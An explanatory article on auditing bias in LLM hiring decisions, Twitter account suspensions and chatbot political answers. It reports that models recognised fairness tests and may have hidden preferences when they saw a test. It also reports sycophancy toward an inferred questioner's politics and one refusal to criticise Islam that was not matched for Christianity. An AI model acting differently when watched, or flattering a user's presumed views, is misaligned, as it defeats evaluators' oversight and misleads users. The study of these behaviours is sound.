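Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The uncertainty range for the difference between these effects includes zero, so the evidence supports saying that order matters about as much as any demographic effect the study measured. This is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. An employer can remove the order effect by shuffling the candidates and averaging several rankings.

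### When a model recognises the test

An employer who receives a few résumés a day apart is unlikely to notice an experiment, but a language model that receives the same application under four different names has much more evidence of one. Vohra and Ravikiran started a new session, showed models the requests they had received earlier, and asked what each request had been for. The models identified these obvious tests as tests of fairness every time when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the time without one.

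They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. They may have been following the instructions, which allowed ties between equally good candidates. They could also have suppressed a preference because the request looked like a test of bias, but they gave equal ranks just as consistently, and described the requests as bias tests just as often, when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Either way, the obvious test could not have revealed a preference.

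The researchers therefore based their ranking results on a disguised version. Each request contained four applications of different quality, and the names rotated so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and each position in the list. When models chose a request's purpose from a list, they labeled 70% of these requests fairness tests. They also chose that label for 74% of similar requests with no racial difference, so the list itself seems to have suggested it. Without the list, they described only 2% of the disguised requests that way. The disguise seems to have worked, although a model's description of a request doesn't prove what influenced its earlier answer.

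### Why other audits found bias

The two audits from 2026 conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, four of the five models rated Black names slightly higher than white ones for hiring. Gao and colleagues, who used many more pairs and so could detect smaller differences, found preferences for Black names of about a point or less in most recent models. Both results are consistent with a small advantage for Black names in some models and none in others.

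Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias when they changed names on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They tested four models, using names associated with race and ethnicity as well as Indian surnames associated with caste. As in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, when a model compared candidates, the order in which they were presented affected its choice.

Other studies have had different results, perhaps partly because they signal race differently. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The models recommended jobs much less strongly to non-white candidates when the advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". These candidates' profiles stated their race, and a further experiment indicated that this explicit label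 was the main cause. The result is a reason for concern about small models and about records that include race, but it does not contradict a null result for names in larger models.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an audit by An and colleagues (2025), using more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models of the time gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. If a model added a point for Black women and subtracted one for Black men, a comparison of all Black names with all white names would show no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran did not examine Black men separately in any of their 36 planned comparisons, so their main result does not rule out such opposite effects.

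Another audit examined software that retrieves résumés by comparing numerical summaries of text, and found that it favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. Retrieval usually happens before an employer asks a model for a yes or no on each candidate. An employer that uses both needs to test both, because a fair yes-or-no decision cannot help someone whose résumé the software never retrieved.

Together, the name tests provide little evidence that current large models generally penalise Black applicants when judging résumés, but they don't show that any particular product is free of bias. An employer can run the same test on its own model, instructions and job advertisements at little cost, and the results may differ from any published average.

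### Using hiring experiments to check the labels

Experiments with fictitious applicants can also expose bias in the data used to train and test hiring software. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment on age discrimination in which researchers had sent about 40,000 résumés to employers in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65 with comparable résumés.

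The researchers trained ordinary prediction models, not language models, to imitate these decisions. They first applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared the groups' false positive rates, meaning how often the software selected people whom employers had not called back. By this measure, one model, a random forest, now slightly favoured older applicants.

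The measure treats the employers' decisions as correct, although the experiment had shown that age influenced them. Sariola and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. Suppose employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the software wrongly selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, 20 of the rejected older applicants missed out only because of theirs, and the software selected 15 of each 20. After correcting those labels, the software has wrongly selected 45 of 120 younger applicants and 5 of 80 older ones, a gap of 31 points.

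In real hiring records, nobody knows how many labels to correct, because the two age groups may differ in ability. In the experiment, the researchers had made the groups comparable, so their callback rates should have been equal. Sariola and colleagues estimated how much being younger had helped each kind of applicant, then changed the decisions in which age seemed to have mattered most until the rates matched. Measured against these corrected labels, the random forest that had seemed to favour older applicants disadvantaged them by 4.2 percentage points. A neural network given the same remedy disadvantaged them by 9.5 points, the gap of about 10% that the standard measure had missed.

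The experiment's design justifies equalising the callback rates, but it does not show which individual decisions were wrong. The researchers used a statistical model to choose which decisions to treat as wrong, and a different choice could change the size of the gap. The results also come from one experiment on age, so they do not show how large the hidden gap would be for race or in a particular employer's records.

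## Account suspensions and political bias: letting each side define the violation

In the age discrimination experiment, researchers could correct biased labels because they had made the older and younger applicants comparable, but they can't do this with the real users of a social network. After the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter suspended supporters of Donald Trump far more often than supporters of Joe Biden. Trump's supporters may have broken the rules more often, for example by spreading more misinformation, but many conservatives distrust the journalists and fact-checkers who usually decide what misinformation is. The two sides therefore dispute what counts as a violation as well as how common violations are in each group.

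### Three sets of judges

Mosleh, Yang, Zaman, Pennycook and Rand studied this dispute in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000. Half had shared #Trump2020 at least once, and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

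To compare the groups' behaviour, the researchers looked at the news links each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). By these ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

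The central step was to replace the fact-checkers with a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats, who rated the same sites. The difference was again about fourfold. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced sample rated the right-leaning New York Post and Daily Mail as relatively trustworthy, along with The New York Times, and gave its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News, so it had not simply marked down right-leaning outlets.

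The researchers handled the disputed label by letting the complaining side define the violation, whereas those studying COMPAS calculated how many hidden offences would overturn a finding. If the difference in behaviour remains under that side's definition, nobody has to decide whether the fact-checkers were biased. Had it disappeared, the study would not have resolved the original dispute. The method is limited because the raters could judge only the sites on the researchers' list. A Republican could give a mainstream newspaper a low rating but could not add an obscure left-wing site missing from the list.

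### What a neutral rule would do

The researchers also simulated politically neutral suspension rules. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, reports their conclusion that such rules would still lead to unequal suspension rates. For example, if every link to a low-quality site carried a 1% chance of suspension, regardless of the poster's politics, someone who posted five such links would have a 4.9% chance of suspension, and someone who posted 20 would have an 18.2% chance.

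The size of the gap in suspensions depends on the form of the rule. Suppose that users in one group post an average of five low-quality links and users in the other an average of 20, with each group following an exponential distribution, in which most people post few links and a few post many. A rule that suspends everyone with more than 20 links would suspend 1.8% of the first group and 37% of the second, a ratio of 20. A neutral rule could therefore turn a fourfold difference in behaviour into a fourfold gap in suspensions or a much larger one. The two ratios in the Twitter data are close, at 4 and 4.4, but that is only weak evidence that Twitter's rule was neutral.

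A biased rule could also produce the same totals as a neutral one. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 accounts.

| | Pro-Trump accounts | Pro-Biden accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared low-quality links | 400 | 100 |
| Neutral rule: suspensions among sharers | 180 (45%) | 45 (45%) |
| Neutral rule: suspensions among others | 0 | 0 |
| Biased rule: suspensions among sharers | 140 (35%) | 35 (35%) |
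| Biased rule: suspensions among others | 40 of 600 (6.7%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |

Both rules suspend 18% of the pro-Trump accounts and 4.5% of the pro-Biden ones. The biased rule is six times as hard on pro-Trump accounts that shared no low-quality links, but an auditor with only the totals and the sharing rates could not see this.

The study therefore supports the claim that unequal suspensions can arise without political bias in the rule. It does not show that Twitter's rule was unbiased, and MIT Sloan acknowledges that the analyses do not exclude bias by the platform. When political leaning and sharing low-quality content are this closely correlated, their effects on suspension are hard to separate.

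### Were the links the reason?

Nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. The period included January 2021, when Twitter suspended Trump over posts it considered likely to provoke unrest. Twitter may have suspended many of his supporters for similar reasons. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021), an earlier study of the same election, counted apparent violations in suspended users' tweets but did not try to infer the reason for any one suspension. Research summarised in *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (2022) found that suspended users shared more right-leaning news but also used more curses and derogatory words.

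Outside the United States, sharing links to unreliable sites does not seem to have affected suspensions. *The Role of Suspended Accounts in Political Discussion on Social Media* (Majó-Vázquez et al., 2021) examined about eight million accounts that were active around the 2017 elections in France, Britain and Germany. Those that Twitter later suspended were no more likely than others to share "fake news". Twitter also suspends accounts for automated sign-ups or for posting the same hashtag at very high volume. If spam or incitement explains most of the American suspensions, the relevant base rate is how often each side did those things, which ratings of news sites cannot measure.

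### Judging posts instead of sites

The raters also share a media environment. Republicans and Democrats may both distrust a site because they have never heard of it, and a site they distrust can still publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided some of these problems by studying individual posts on X (formerly Twitter). In the Community Notes programme, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

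Between January 2023 and June 2024, 19,569 English-language notes in their data reached that standard, 13,658 on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats. The ratio is 2.3 because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts and raters approved those notes 1.5 times as often (10.4%, compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts). An excess of Democratic note-writers could account for some of the difference in proposals. It less naturally explains the difference in approvals, though approval depends on how well people write the notes as well as on whether the posts are misleading.

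Renault and colleagues also checked how much each side posted. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, so Republicans did not receive more notes merely by posting more. That comparison ignores how many people saw each post, and widely seen posts presumably attract more notes. Even so, because the result concerns the claims themselves, it is better evidence than the site ratings that the two sides differ in how often they post misleading claims.

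### Agreeing on what is false but not on what to punish

Democrats and Republicans who accept the same definition of misinformation can still disagree about whether a platform should punish it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. Democrats supported removing a headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Republicans considered removal censorship 65% of the time, and Democrats 29%. The gap in support for removal was about as large among people who agreed that the headlines were inaccurate.

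A Republican could therefore accept every rating in the *Nature* study and still object that Twitter chose to punish something his side does more. The IRS faces a similar objection when it concentrates on overclaimed credits instead of hidden income. Enforcing a different rule might have shifted some of the suspensions toward liberals. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2009 and 2019 liberals shared statements by members of Congress that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. Retweets of politicians are a small part of what people post, so the finding doesn't show that a rule against toxicity would have suspended more liberals, but it is a reason to doubt that every reasonable rule would produce the same political gap.

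### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their chatbots

Chatbots have since faced accusations of political bias too, and there is often no agreed right answer against which to check their responses. Developers have therefore tested whether a model treats opposing political requests alike. This resembles experiments that change only the name on a résumé, except that changing the political side of a request also changes what the model has to write about.

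OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as giving personal political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, the rate could be up to 1%.

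Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The difference could come from the models or from the questions. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why America funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative one is why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion. It isn't obvious that these are equally provocative, since the first is an attack on a policy and the second is a proposal for one.

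Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one request concerns Democratic healthcare policies and the other concerns Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
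| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but in a check, GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Claude ran with its usual system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so small differences in the table may not reflect the models themselves.

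### What independent tests found

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, reran Anthropic's test on newer models and added one of their own. They gave each model the same instruction for both subjects in each of 50 opposing pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. Another model judged whether the two answers used similar rhetoric and framing.

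| Model | Anthropic's test | Similar framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The two tests use different scales, so the lower numbers on the right do not show how much bias Anthropic's test missed. Both tests rank these four models in the same order, which suggests that the tests differ more in how much symmetry they require than in which models they rate as more even-handed. The framing score also shows only that two answers differ, not which side benefits.

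Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the left-only share was 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. But the Post had told the models to answer in 30 words or fewer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test and relaxes the conditions one at a time.

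| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would reject it. The essay kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer labelled left and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one labelled right. Like the Republican ratings of news sites, this gives each side some say in the definition. Some signs of bias remained after this filtering. Other models judged the overall leaning of the answers to the remaining questions, and rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% solidly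 left. They rated 81% of Claude's answers even-handed.

Ordinary users have also judged chatbots. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. This supports the conservative complaint about chatbots, although cross-party ratings weakened the one about Twitter. But the chatbot ratings establish only how the answers appear, and *Measuring Perceived Slant*, the paper behind the dashboard, cautions that people may perceive accurate information as slanted.

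### Which two prompts are parallel?

All the paired tests depend on the assumption that an unbiased model would treat the two requests alike, and people with different politics will often disagree about whether it should. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular doctrines and practices. Phan and colleagues treat the requests as equivalent and the difference as bias. Someone who thinks that Muslims, as a minority in America, face more danger from sweeping criticism would dispute the pairing. Another of their pairs matches gun control, which is a policy, with Second Amendment rights, which are constitutional rights, so even a fair writer would use different arguments about them.

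Mirror-image wording does not guarantee a parallel test either. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share rose to 85–93% when the question began "As a progressive Democrat" and fell to 14–43% when it began "As a conservative Republican".

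The conservative introduction had a much larger effect, partly because the answers had less room to move left. The models also seemed to assume that a question without a political introduction came from someone on the left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Models cannot reliably report what drives their answers, but the shifts show that a test with one supposedly neutral questioner may not predict how a model will answer a conservative.

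*Poli-Bias* (2026) bases its prompt pairs on international law instead of political symmetry. Each pair describes legally equivalent situations involving different countries, and the differences in a model's answers are compared with those in control pairs. The law gives an auditor an external reason to treat two prompts as parallel, but the situations may not be equally plausible. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. This could be political bias, or it could reflect the models' estimates that one country is less likely to do what the prompt describes. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how often each country does such things.
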